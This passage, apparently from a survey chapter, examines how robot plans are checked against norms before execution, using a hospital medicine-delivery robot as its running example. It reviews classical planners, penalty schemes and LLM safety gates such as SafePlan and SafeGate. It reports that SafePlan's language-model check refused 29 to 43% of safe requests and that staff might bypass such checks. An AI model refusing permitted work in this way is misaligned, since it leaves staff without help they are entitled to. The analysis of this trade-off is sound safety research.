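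Uncertainty about the initial state also multiplies the work of checking. If three predicates are unknown, there are eight possible starting states, and the program can approve the plan only if it passes from all eight. With twenty unknown predicates, there are more than a million. The hospital robot's repaired plan fails even if the only unknown is whether the cabinet is locked. If somebody has already unlocked it, "unlock cabinet" is not executable, so the plan would need a branch that skips that action.

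Actions that a plan leaves partly unspecified have a similar effect. In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans*, Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues consider a plan to build a refugee camp that includes collecting intelligence about a site but does not yet say which site. One rule brings a norm into force wherever the agent collects intelligence, and two others each add a norm for one particular site. Their algorithm goes through all eight combinations of these potentially applicable rules and keeps the three combinations that are possible. With ten such rules, there would be 1,024 combinations for a single action. A hospital that wants a quick check should therefore require plans to name the room, the patient and the medicine.

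### Filter, search constraint or plan library

The simplest approach is to check a plan after the planner finishes. This requires no changes to the planner, but the filter does not produce a better plan. A planner that generates shorter plans first would start with the hospital's four-action plan. It might then propose two five-action plans, one missing the identity check and the other missing the step of locking the cabinet. The filter would reject all three before it reached the six-action plan.

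A planner can avoid this by testing norms while it searches. As soon as a partial plan contains an absolute violation, the planner drops it and all its continuations. In the hospital case, it would drop every plan that begins with unlocking the cabinet, taking the medicine and leaving.

Krzisch and Meneguzzi built both arrangements. They started from Graphplan, a planner that builds a layered graph of facts and actions and searches it backwards from the goal. Their "naive" version finds all solutions at a given level of the graph and then filters them, while another backtracks during the search when it detects a violation. They also wrote two planners that search forwards from the initial state. One reconstructs the partial plan whenever it tests a norm, and the other stores the status of the norms with each partial plan.

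Krzisch and Meneguzzi tested the four planners on blocksworld, a standard problem about stacking blocks, and on a domain of their own in which a norm forbids driving while drunk. For norms that forbid or require an action in a given context, all the planners except the backtracking Graphplan ran out of time or memory at around the fiftieth blocksworld problem. In the drink-driving domain, however, the forward planners were faster than both versions of Graphplan. Krzisch and Meneguzzi suggest that blocksworld may allow more actions in parallel or that their drink-driving problems may have been easier.

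Testing norms during the search clearly helped Graphplan on blocksworld. The forward planners also test norms during the search, but they failed on blocksworld at about the same point as the filter, so the choice of search method mattered at least as much as when the norms were tested.

The results were different for norms about whole sequences. The backtracking Graphplan does not handle them, because it would have to carry the status of each norm backwards through the search. The naive version solved only small blocksworld problems with such norms. The two forward planners performed similarly, but the one that stores the status of the norms did better on large problems.

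Another way to check during the search is to write the check into the planning problem, so that an ordinary planner can solve it. Krzisch and Meneguzzi describe a system by Panagiotidi and colleagues that adds an action to test norm compliance after each step. This action has to go through every combination of predicates that a norm could concern. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially, Krzisch and Meneguzzi consider the method feasible only for small problems.

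In the third arrangement, engineers write a library of plans in advance, and the planner selects one and fills in the details. Oren and colleagues represent each plan as a tree in which some steps are alternatives. To prepare the ground for a refugee camp, for example, the agent can clear the area itself or have another organization do it. Their norms restrict the details of an action. An obligation might specify that if the agent clears the area itself, it must do so within certain coordinates. The agent could avoid this restriction by having the other organization clear the area.

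Staff can read every plan in a library before the robot uses any of them, but the robot can carry out only the plans in the library. If the hospital's library has only the four-action plan, the program can refuse it but cannot add the two missing actions. Oren and colleagues also point out that whoever writes a plan can rarely foresee all the norms that will apply when an agent uses it.

Some norm-aware agents check only the next step of a plan, not the whole plan. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, add such a mechanism on top of whatever program already chooses the agent's actions. It blocks actions that a norm forbids and triggers actions that a norm requires. In their example, search-and-rescue robots go from room to room, and one team's norms require a robot to tell the others that it has surveyed a room before it moves on. Another team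 may have different rules, so the norm should not be built into the robot.

Testing one step at a time takes little computation, but it can lead the robot into a dead end. Suppose that one norm obliges the hospital robot to leave a patient's room when the doctors begin their round, and another forbids it to leave the room with medicine in its tray. The robot may comply with both norms at every step, but if the doctors arrive before it hands over the medicine, every next action will violate one of them. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, accept this limitation to avoid lookahead. They distinguish weak compliance, which allows an agent to abort before it violates a norm, from strong compliance, which requires it to carry on indefinitely without a violation. (Gelfond and Lobo use the same terms for different notions.) No agent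 can be strongly compliant with every possible set of norms, since some sets are inconsistent. Their architecture therefore includes a separate component for handling exceptions when a violation occurs.

### When no plan complies

Suppose patient p is unconscious and wears no wristband, so the robot cannot check p's identity. Every plan that delivers the medicine then breaks the second norm. The program can refuse, ask a person, or choose the plan whose violations carry the lowest penalty.

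A refusal is most useful if it includes the reason. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes a method for finding a reason. In its example, a plan contains one good action and two bad ones. Either bad action is enough to make the plan impermissible, so the system can name just one of them as its reason, but this can be unhelpful. If the program reported only that the cabinet was open, hospital staff would fix that and then get a second refusal because of the identity check. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) develops explanations that compare a plan with an alternative, which would suit a nurse who asks why the robot cannot go straight to room 4.

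Asking a person makes sense when they have authority that the robot lacks. A nurse who knows p could confirm the identity, or take the medicine and deliver it herself. Shams and colleagues give an example of this division of labour, in which a program offers people responding to an earthquake several courses of action and helps them decide which to follow. But asking takes time, and at three in the morning there may be nobody to ask.

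Shams and colleagues let the program choose by assigning a value to each goal and a cost to each violation:

Utility(π) = (sum of the values of the goals that plan π achieves) − (sum of the costs of the norms that π violates)

They implemented this in answer set programming and proved the implementation sound and complete. The main argument for assigning penalties to violations is that norms can conflict, and an agent that treats them all as absolute then can't act. Breaking a minor norm may also be better than breaking a more important one or giving up an important goal. In a hospital, refusing to act may harm a patient who needs the medicine.

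In the earthquake example, the choice of plan depends heavily on the values assigned to goals and violations. Running a hospital earns 25 points and organizing a camp for survivors earns 18. Building a shelter too soon after a shock loses 5 points, and failing to stop the water supply after detecting poison loses 10. Suppose that one plan achieves both goals but breaks both norms, while another only runs the hospital and breaks no norms. The violating plan has a utility of 43 − 15 = 28 and the compliant plan 25, so the program would choose to keep distributing water in which it had detected poison. If the penalty for that violation were 14 instead of 10, the program would choose the compliant plan.

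Another problem is that Shams and colleagues require a plan to achieve at least one goal, so the program never compares its options with doing nothing. If the only available plan achieves a goal worth 5 points by violating a norm with a penalty of 10, that plan is still optimal, even though its utility is −5. A hospital that used this method would have to add doing nothing as an option.

A penalty can also be too low to have any effect. Krzisch and Meneguzzi's planner minimizes the number of actions plus the penalties for violations. For the hospital robot, the four-action plan totals 4 points plus two penalties, and the compliant plan totals 6 points. If each penalty is less than one point, the robot will routinely leave the cabinet open and skip the identity check, even when nothing prevents it from complying. If each penalty is above one point, the robot complies whenever this takes only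 one extra action per norm, but it could still violate a norm if complying took enough extra actions.

The objection is strongest for norms that protect someone other than the person who benefits from the violation. If a delivery to the wrong patient only adds a penalty to the plan's score, enough on-time deliveries can make up for it, although the patient who got the wrong medicine gains nothing from them. The hospital could avoid this by ranking its norms and comparing plans on the most important norm first, so that no number of smaller advantages outweighs it. It could also keep a few norms absolute and assign penalties only to the rest. I expect the identity check to be absolute and a norm about, say, using the service lift to carry a penalty, but the hospital has to decide this, and the program cannot derive it.

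### Norms that change during operation

So far the set of norms has been fixed, but in practice it can change. A nurse may tell the robot in the morning that it can deliver to room 4, and in the afternoon that it should not. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) handles such changes with a rule that works out what a person currently permits from everything that person has said. The result of this rule is one of a plan's preconditions. When the person says something new, the result can change, and nobody has to rewrite the plan.

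For sensitive actions they assume that anything a person has not permitted is forbidden. A permission can then be defeated in two ways:

- The person later states a prohibition that covers everything the permission covers.
- The person states a prohibition, earlier or later, that covers the action in question but only part of what the permission covers.

Suppose a doctor tells the hospital robot that it may deliver medicines but not opioids. Opioids are forbidden whichever she says first, because the prohibition is narrower than the permission. If she later says that the robot may bring morphine to patient p, that becomes an exception. But if she then repeats that it must not deliver opioids, the repetition cancels the exception, even if she only meant to remind the robot of the general rule.

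Olson and colleagues tested the method with SocialBot, a program that talks to people in Microsoft Teams, learns what they like and answers questions about their preferences. If it hasn't learned what someone likes, it replies that it doesn't know. If it has but isn't allowed to tell, it replies that it can't say. This answers the objection that a program can't tell impossible actions from forbidden ones when norms are written as preconditions.

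SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 of the test's artificial dialogues, which covered every type of conflict between two statements. Olson and colleagues built the dialogues from the cases that their rules distinguish and labelled the right answers themselves, so the result mainly shows that the program implements the rules and interprets the sentences correctly. In one dialogue, Plato first says not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then says that his preferences about juice may be shared. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the answer labelled correct is "I can't say", because the two statements only partly overlap and the prohibition takes precedence. But a listener could reasonably take Plato's second remark as an exception for juice.

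The method has further limits for a robot. SocialBot performs only one kind of action and follows one person's norms at a time, while a hospital robot hears from doctors, nurses and patients who may disagree. Olson and colleagues also reduce obligations to permissions, so telling the program that it must share something only allows it to do so when asked. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) do act on obligations. Once an obligation's precondition is true, the agent stops pursuing its own reward and makes the obligation's postcondition its goal. When these agents are unsure which norms exist, they may comply with any norm whose probability is above a threshold.

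If a norm changes after the check but before the robot has finished, the earlier approval is no longer reliable. The program can repeat the check on the remaining actions, starting from the current state and using the updated norms.

### Principles that depend on alternatives or intentions

Checking the hospital's two norms requires only the current state and the next action, but many moral principles require more information. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) added a utility to each action and each fact in an ordinary planning model, with negative numbers for whatever is morally bad. They defined six principles for judging a whole plan and worked out how hard it is to check each one.

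| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Complexity of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | none of its actions is bad in itself | polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | every harm in the final state would still be there if the agent skipped any of the plan's actions | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would avoid any of the harms in the final state | PSPACE-complete |
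| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | no action is bad in itself, the goal contains something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means to the goal, and the final state has positive utility | co-NP-complete |

Checking a plan against the deontological principle takes time proportional to the plan's length, because the program looks up each action once. The hospital's norms are almost as easy to check, although whether they forbid an action also depends on the state.

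Checking a plan against the utilitarian or Asimovian principle requires comparing it with everything else the agent could have done, so the check is as hard as planning. The Asimovian principle can also forbid every option. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless the agent pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. Pulling the lever and doing nothing each lead to harm that the other would have avoided, so the principle permits neither.

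To apply the do-no-harm principle, the program compares a plan only with versions of it that leave out actions. But it has to check every combination of actions the agent could skip, because a harm may disappear only if the agent skips several of them. A six-action plan has 64 such combinations, and a thirty-action plan has more than a billion. The problem is co-NP-complete, which means that a combination that avoids the harm is easy to verify, but no known method always finds one quickly. For short hospital plans, the program could try them all.

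The program also needs the agent's goal as input to apply the last two principles in the table. Lindner and colleagues count a harmful fact as a means if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from achieving its goal. Suppose that a patient must be awake to be handed medicine, and that waking someone counts as a harm. If the robot wakes patient p for the handover, the harm is a means, because p would not get the medicine without it. If the same action also wakes p's neighbour, that harm is a side effect. Either harm is enough for the do-no-harm principle to forbid the plan, while the principle about instrumental harm forbids it only because the robot wakes p.

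This test replaces intention with a relation between a goal and the effects of actions. The replacement works only if the stated goal is the agent's real one, and people's intentions can be more complicated. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of Louis, who plans to kill his uncle but runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him when he hit the pedestrian. A program could not work this out from the preconditions and effects of driving.

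*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) argues that moral behaviour is limited by what an agent can compute. This gives robot designers a reason to prefer rules about particular actions and states, even where they would accept a broader principle in theory. They can use the broader principle when they write the rules, because they have more time then than the robot has before it acts.

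The principles in the table cover only harm in the final state, so, as under Meyer's definition, a robot may cause harm if it undoes the harm before the plan ends. To avoid this, Lindner and colleagues suggest that the designer add a fact that becomes true when the harm occurs and that no action can make false again.

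## Tests on plans written by language models

A classical planner builds plans only from the actions in its table, so the robot can in principle carry out every step. When someone tells a robot that uses a language model to take Paul his medicine, the model instead writes steps that are likely given its training, and these may include a skill the robot lacks or a cabinet that is not in the room. The steps may also differ each time, so staff cannot read the plans in advance as they could with a plan library. These problems have made the old idea of testing a plan's conditions before the robot moves attractive again.

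A request can be dangerous even if the robot can carry out every step of the plan. *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who tells a robot to put a basketball on grandma's seat. Developers train language models mainly to refuse harmful questions, but here the danger comes from the scene rather than the words. A check for such robots therefore has to cover requests as well as plans.

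### SafePlan

SafePlan uses a language model to judge each request at three levels. The model first identifies the action, the people and objects involved, and the location. It then considers whether a law forbids the action (the societal level), whether a workplace policy or someone's role forbids it (the organizational level), and whether it could harm the particular person involved, for instance because of an allergy (the individual level). At each level, the model labels the request "forbidden" or "permissible". An action that a law or policy requires counts as permissible, and so does one that no rule forbids.

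Obi and colleagues write these criteria as logical formulas in the model's instructions. No program evaluates the formulas, so the model itself determines whether a law forbids the action. In Gelfond and Lobo's policy language, by contrast, the hospital writes down what it forbids and a solver draws conclusions from those rules.

If the request passes, a model writes invariants, preconditions and postconditions for the task. For example, before the robot picks up an object, the object must be on the list of things in the scene, and the robot must be at the object's location, have the skill of picking things up and not already be holding the object. A second model receives these conditions as guidance while it writes the robot's code. A language model then compares the code with the conditions, so this check does not cover any condition that the first model left out.

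To test the labels, Obi and colleagues put together 621 requests with scene descriptions, 127 safe and 494 unsafe. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged each request twice, once with an ordinary system prompt and once with SafePlan's. With the ordinary prompt, the models accepted every safe request but also 61 to 86% of the unsafe ones. SafePlan's prompt reduced acceptance of unsafe requests to 6 to 8%, but it also reduced acceptance of safe requests to 57 to 71%.

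Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how common unsafe requests are. Four fifths of the requests in the benchmark are unsafe, so a program that refused everything would be right 80% of the time, compared with 85 to 88% for SafePlan. Suppose that only 10 in every 1,000 requests to the hospital robot are unsafe. If the best model's rates carried over, SafePlan would stop about nine of those 10 but also refuse nearly 290 harmless requests. Nurses would probably stop using the robot or find a way around the check.

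Results also varied by type of work. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, SafePlan accepted 5% of unsafe requests to manipulate objects but 29% of unsafe requests for assistance to people, which are the closest to a hospital robot's work. The 29% comes from only 45 requests, and GPT-4o accepted 11% of the same ones. Obi and colleagues report no significant difference between the two prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro (p = 1.0), but their own counts contradict this. SafePlan's prompt alone was right on 268 requests and the ordinary prompt alone on 37, a difference far too large to be chance.

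There is much less evidence for the condition check. Obi and colleagues tested it in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, on 18 tasks known to cause errors in earlier systems. Six involved objects missing from the scene, six involved skills the robot might lack, and six used ambiguous words such as "couch" for "sofa". GPT-4o alone averaged a 22% success rate, while the three models with SafePlan reached 84 to 95%. But the success rate counts blocked faulty code as a success. In the six tasks about missing objects, GPT-4o with SafePlan scored 100% without running any code. Blocking was the right result there, but the score measures how well the check finds faults, not how often the robot completes its task. None of the three categories involved a norm, so the experiment tested whether the plans could be executed, not whether they complied with norms.

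### SafeGate

The same group's next system, SafeGate, is the safety gate mentioned earlier, whose contracts consist of invariants, guards and abort conditions. It still uses a language model to look for hazards, but a fixed procedure determines the response.

The model receives the command, a description of the scene, what the system knows about the user, and a description of the robot's abilities. It looks for hazards first in the task itself, then in the surroundings, then in relation to the user. At each level it considers four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational (the robot may be unable to do the task safely) and consequential (the result may be dangerous even if the action is not). Obi and colleagues adapted these four kinds from ISO safety standards for machinery and personal care robots. For each hazard, the model records how severe it is and whether the robot could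 prevent it. It also lists missing information and marks which gaps are critical.

The program then matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people, which contains the conditions for preventing it. The gate applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

- Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
- Defer to a person if the model does not know whether a severe hazard is preventable, if no template covers a hazard, if critical information is missing, or if the model is unsure about a hazard of critical severity.
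- Authorize the command otherwise.

The gate always makes the same decision from the same hazard report, so staff can trace a refusal to a particular rule. But the report still depends on the language model, and if the model misses a hazard, the gate will authorize the command as though the hazard did not exist.

For an authorized command, the program builds the contract by filling in the matching templates with the people and objects involved. A planner receives the contract as instructions in ordinary language and writes a plan. A verifier then predicts the state after each step, including where the robot is, what it holds, which doors are open and how close people are. It uses these states to test the invariants and guards and to check that no abort condition is ever true. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, the system rejects the command. Obi and colleagues say the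 verifier uses Z3, a program that determines whether logical constraints can all be true together, but the procedure they describe in detail is a step-by-step simulation much like the one in the previous section.

A test on 230 tasks compared SafeGate's decisions with those of four other methods. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same information as SafeGate in a single prompt and could authorize, defer or reject. The other two, SELP and RoboGuard, cannot defer. SELP extracts constraints from the text of the command, and RoboGuard uses rules written in advance.

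| Method | Safe tasks authorized | Unsafe tasks authorized | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | cannot defer |

Neither SafeGate nor the two language models on their own authorized any of the 100 unsafe tasks, but SafeGate let the robot do far more of the safe ones. SafeGate should have asked for clarification on all 46 ambiguous tasks, but it did so on only about 13. Obi and colleagues interpret the low figure partly as a strength, because the system resolves some ambiguities by reasoning, but they also write that deferral needs further work. They do not say how many of the remaining ambiguous tasks SafeGate authorized and how many it rejected. If someone tells the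 hospital robot to take "the bottle" to "the person in room 4", and the room has two beds, a robot that asks too often is safer than one that guesses.

A perfect score on 100 unsafe tasks is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and that limit holds only if the tasks resemble what people will ask for in practice. SafeGate's developers made the comparison with SELP and RoboGuard, and they also assembled the benchmark and wrote the first version of the hazard library.

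This benchmark covered only the stages up to the gate's decision, so it did not test the contracts. In a further experiment with 30 hazardous simulated scenarios, SafeGate blocked all of them, while RoboGuard authorized 28. SafeGate draws up a contract only for a command it has authorized, so this experiment did not test the contracts either. Obi and colleagues did run the contract stages on a real robot, but they describe the outcome only in words, saying that the invariants provided a "useful runtime shield". They give no figure for how often the verifier caught a bad plan or rejected a good one. The contract stages are the part of SafeGate that matters most to a hospital that wants to enforce its two norms as guards.

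### Language models and formal validators as judges

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) also uses a language model for the final judgment, although it first translates the task into temporal logic. It is designed to find actions in the wrong order, missing prerequisites and redundant steps in household plans, not violations of norms. The model examines each action together with its neighbours and decides whether to keep, move or remove it, or to insert a missing step before it. For example, in a plan for making tea, it should detect that no step adds the tea.

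One test applied the method to plans that small language models had written for household tasks, and counted differences from reference plans. When a Claude model did the checking, ordering errors fell from 16.5 to 9.5 per plan, but missing actions hardly changed, from 10.3 to 10.2. Missing actions are the more serious problem for safety, since leaving out an identity check is an error of this kind. The measure of ordering errors is also crude. It compares the two plans position by position, so one extra step at the beginning can make every later step count as an error.

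Removing the temporal logic raised ordering errors only from 9.5 to 9.8. The formula for the tea task may explain why. It requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve, but does not specify the order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it. Grigorev and colleagues acknowledge that the system has difficulty with complex temporal dependencies and parallel tasks, and that it needs a better way of relating plans to what the robot can do.

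A formal validator such as VAL applies the action descriptions step by step, without needing to interpret the plan, and always gives the same verdict on the same plan. In SafeGen-LLM, Fan and colleagues used VAL's verdicts to train language models. The model first learned from valid plans and then wrote several plans for each new problem, with a higher reward the closer a plan came to passing every test. On 50 test problems in each of four domains, the average success rate of Qwen3-14B, an open model, rose from 1% to 95.5%. When another program returned the errors to the model for another attempt, the rate reached 97.5%. An untrained model with the same help reached only 25%, so a validator that keeps bad plans from the robot may still leave it without a good one.

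Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, trained smaller models that can run on a robot's own computer. They kept only problems in which the original plan broke the safety constraint and another plan reached the goal without breaking it. A model trained on plans for problems without constraints reached the goal in 17.5% of test problems, and 80% of those plans broke a constraint. After training on the selected problems, the model reached the goal in 59.5%, and fewer than 1% of those plans broke a constraint. A test for the hospital robot should likewise include requests where the quickest plan leaves the cabinet open, because otherwise a planner could pass without considering the norm.

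The validator can also check plans while a model is still reasoning. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the reasoning contains a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses the model, has it write down its current plan, and sends the plan to VAL. If the plan is valid, the model stops. If the plan has no error but is incomplete, the model continues. If a step fails, the system describes the failure to the model, and if the same failure keeps recurring, tells it to rethink the whole plan.

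Stopping early helps because a model can write a correct plan and then replace it with a wrong one. In one domain, about passengers and lifts, 84% of the largest model's failures came after it had written a valid plan. Across five domains, SafeInferCom raised this model's success rate from 82.8% to 93.2%, and to 98.4% when the system also reported errors in finished plans back to the model. With both kinds of help, the smallest model's rate rose only from 10.4% to 19.6%. In these tests, an "unsafe" plan was mostly one with a false precondition, so the figures measure whether plans can be executed more than whether they follow norms.

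Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all the same problems, and a classical planner needs the same PDDL files as the validator. One reason to use a language model anyway is speed on large problems. Fan and colleagues gave 48 difficult block-stacking problems to Fast Downward, which solved 13 within five minutes each, and to GPT-5.2, which solved all 48. Another reason is that some household simulators can check a sequence of actions but have no ready-made planner. Neither reason applies to the hospital robot, which has only six actions. For that robot, it would be simpler to have a language model translate the nurse's request into a goal and a classical planner find the plan, though the translation could be wrong.

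Xu and colleagues state the main limit of formal validation in both studies: a plan is valid only relative to the description the validator received. In an experiment for SLoSa, a model converted photographs of blocks into a PDDL problem, another model wrote the plan, and a robot arm carried out only plans that the validator had accepted. With the fully trained model, the validator accepted 19 of 30 plans, and the arm completed 14. The other five failed because the arm placed a block inaccurately or could not reach high enough, and the PDDL file covered neither problem.

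### Working out what the plan still owes

Most of these checks look for what a plan must not do. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, built a program for in-car assistants that also works out which actions a policy requires. Although such an assistant is not a robot in the usual sense, it controls windows, climate and lights by calling named actions, so the same method could work for the hospital robot.

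A language model first translates the manufacturer's written policy into rules. One rule is that when the assistant switches on the air conditioning, it must close every window that is more than 20% open. Suppose the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, one rear window is closed and the other is 10% open. The assistant drafts a reply that switches on the air conditioning. Before any command runs, the program predicts the state after the draft, finds two windows above the limit, and returns the two missing commands with their arguments filled in. If the assistant adds them, the program predicts the state again, finds no more missing commands and accepts the draft.

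The prediction matters because the actions in a draft can create new obligations. If all the windows are closed but the draft includes opening them to 50% and switching on the air conditioning, the rule applies to the predicted state but not to the present one. When the program cannot predict what an action will do to a window, it marks the window's position as unknown, which is more cautious than the STRIPS rule of assuming that the position stays the same.

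The benefit in testing was small. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the assistant, the system solved 16 of 30 tasks on all three tries, compared with 15 for the organizers' baseline. It solved 24 tasks at least once in three tries, compared with 20 for the baseline. Each try used more than four times as many tokens as the baseline, and each turn of the conversation took 19 seconds instead of 3. The test covered the whole system, which includes 25 other checks, so it does not isolate the effect of the obligations.

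Bouchekir and colleagues trace many of the remaining failures to parts of the policy that no executable rule covers. The program did worst on ambiguous requests. Code can verify that the assistant asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. SafeGate had a similar weakness, although its design allows for deferral.

### Which models the tests used

| System | What gives the verdict | Models in the tests |
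|---|---|---|
| SafePlan | language model | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| VerifyLLM | language model | Llama 3.2 1B, a Claude model |
| SafeGate | fixed rules applied to a model's hazard report | GPT-4o; Gemini 2.5 Flash for comparison |
| SafeGen-LLM | formal validator | Mistral 7B, Llama 8B, Qwen3 14B; GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5.2 for comparison |
| SafeInferCom | formal validator | distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (7B, 14B, 32B), two other small models |
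| SLoSa | formal validator | Qwen3 4B and 14B, Llama 8B; GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 for comparison |
| In-car assistant | compiled rules, with a language model for uncertain cases | Claude Opus 4.8 |

Developers have since replaced most of the commercial models in the table, so the acceptance rates in SafePlan and SafeGate are for models that few people would now choose. The prompt may matter as much as the model. GPT-4o accepted 74% of unsafe requests with the ordinary prompt in SafePlan's test, but none in SafeGate's, where it could defer. The two tests used different requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but with a gap this large, it is hard to attribute either figure to GPT-4o alone.

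SLoSa reports results for two models from 2026 on 200 problems with safety constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a fully valid plan for 26.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 for 31.0%. Almost none of their failures were recorded as constraint violations. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 146 plans with a false precondition and only one executable plan that broke a constraint. But the validator checked the constraints only on executable plans, so the 146 plans with a false precondition might have broken some as well.

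Xu and colleagues had every model answer without first writing out its reasoning, so these low scores do not show that current models are poor planners in general. GPT-5.2, an older model, solved all 48 of the difficult block-stacking problems but took about 100 seconds on each, which suggests that it could do more work before answering. A robot that must respond to a nurse within a few seconds may face conditions closer to those in the test by Xu and colleagues, where the precondition test would catch most of the errors.

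### Robots without named actions

All these systems assume that the plan consists of named actions, but many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that the output is commonly either a sequence of tokens that each stand for a small piece of motion or a continuous trajectory. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, can also look at a scene and issue commands for the position of a robot's hand without special training. It succeeded in only 22% of attempts on 42 simulated tasks, though this was slightly more than the best trained policy in the comparison.

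If the hospital robot worked like this, it might output an instruction to move its gripper four centimetres to the left and close it. No action called "hand m to p" would appear, so there would be no preconditions to test, no postconditions to add to a state, and nothing for the identity norm to forbid. A program could still reject movements that are too fast or enter a closed-off area. But the coordinates wouldn't show whether the robot was giving medicine to the right patient, because the arm could make the same movement for the wrong one.

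Some of these models state a subtask in words before they move. A program could compare "hand the medicine to the patient" with the norms and stop the robot if the robot has not checked the patient's identity. However, this check is useful only if the movements that follow carry out the stated subtask. For the robot in the table of six actions, an engineer has written a routine for each action name. A vision-language-action model instead learns the link between words and movements, and that link may fail in a room unlike those in its training data.

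Qin and colleagues also describe systems in which a general model selects and coordinates separate skills, some of them learned. If each skill has a name and an engineer has declared its conditions, the check applies to the choice of skills as to any other plan. It does not apply to what happens inside a skill, so the hospital would have to make "check identity" and "hand over medicine" separate skills. If a single learned skill called "deliver medicine" covered both, the program could not detect whether the robot had skipped the identity check.

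## Conditions and norms missing from the description

A pre-execution check covers only what somebody has written down. The description of an action may lack a precondition or an effect, and the hospital may not have written a norm for every harm it wants to avoid.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, used a rowing boat to explain why preconditions go missing. To cross a river in one, a traveller needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. The boat must also have no holes and must not be chained to the bank. However long the list becomes, a reader can think of something else that would prevent the crossing. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. In the hospital, "hand m to p in r" has three preconditions, but even when all three hold, the handover will fail if p is asleep, has both hands full or is lying out of the robot's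 reach.

McCarthy's solution was to let a program assume that the boat will work unless it has information about an obstacle, and to withdraw that conclusion if such information arrives. The hospital's program makes a similar assumption whenever it treats an action as executable because all the listed preconditions are true. A robot needs some assumption of this kind because it could never finish ruling out every possible obstacle.

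Effects are just as hard to list. If the robot opens a ward door, the declared effect is that the door is open, but noise from the corridor may also wake a patient, and a confused patient may walk out. Accounting for such indirect effects is known as the ramification problem.

STRIPS solves the frame problem by assuming that an action leaves unchanged every fact its description does not mention. This makes a missing effect worse, because the program then predicts, without evidence, that the affected fact stays the same.

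Staff often find out that a precondition is missing because the robot tries the action and fails. But if an effect or a norm is missing, the robot can complete its plan without the program recording any violation.

### A basket in front of the fire exit

Suppose the hospital fits the robot with an arm and has it collect laundry. The new action "set b down at x" requires the robot to be at x and holding b. Afterwards, b is at x and the robot no longer holds it. The hospital also adds a norm that forbids any state containing "exit 2 blocked".

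The robot stops in the corridor, right in front of exit 2, and its next planned action is to set the basket down. The predicted state, {robot at corridor 2, basket at corridor 2}, does not contain "exit 2 blocked", so that predicate counts as false and the check passes. The declared effect and the norm are both correct, but nothing in the description links a basket in the corridor to a blocked exit.

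An engineer could add "exit 2 blocked" to the postconditions of setting something down in that corridor. But then every action that removes a basket would have to delete that fact. If there were two baskets, picking up one would delete it while the other still blocked the exit.

A derived predicate avoids this. No action adds or deletes it, because the program works it out from other facts by a rule. In PDDL, the rule could be

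```
(:derived (exit-blocked ?e - exit)
  (exists (?b - item ?x - place)
    (and (at ?b ?x)
         (in-front-of ?x ?e)
         (bulky ?b))))
```

The engineer also has to record that corridor 2 is in front of exit 2 and that the basket is bulky. After each action, the program applies the transition rule and then the derived rule before testing the norms. The predicted state now includes "exit 2 blocked", so the program rejects the plan. If there are two baskets, the exit counts as blocked until the robot has removed both.

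However, someone had to think of this rule, and it still has gaps. It covers only bulky items, so the robot itself can still park in front of the exit, and four small parcels can together block a door. A basket can also hold open a fire door that should close in a fire, which is a different danger and needs a different predicate. An engineer can add a rule for each case, but only after noticing it.

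A program can find some of the gaps. For each norm, it can search the action descriptions and derived rules for anything that could make the forbidden fact true. If it finds nothing, no plan that starts without the fact can violate that norm, so something is probably missing. This test would have caught the original problem with exit 2, but it would miss the parked robot because the program can already derive "exit 2 blocked" from the rule for baskets.

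### Where the conditions come from

Engineers usually describe an action in general terms and leave out conditions that apply only to particular locations. *RAIDER* gives the example of putting a mug into a coffee machine. A standard description of "place" requires the robot to be holding the mug, but not that the machine is empty, so the check passes even if another mug is already inside. Adding a condition to "place" that the destination must be empty would be wrong for a table, which can hold many mugs, so the engineer would need a separate action for coffee machines.

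A manufacturer's manual contains more about the particular machine, but the people who wrote it have never seen the ward. They also wrote it for people, who can interpret a warning to keep the robot clear of exits. Before a program can use that warning, someone at the hospital has to specify which places it covers.

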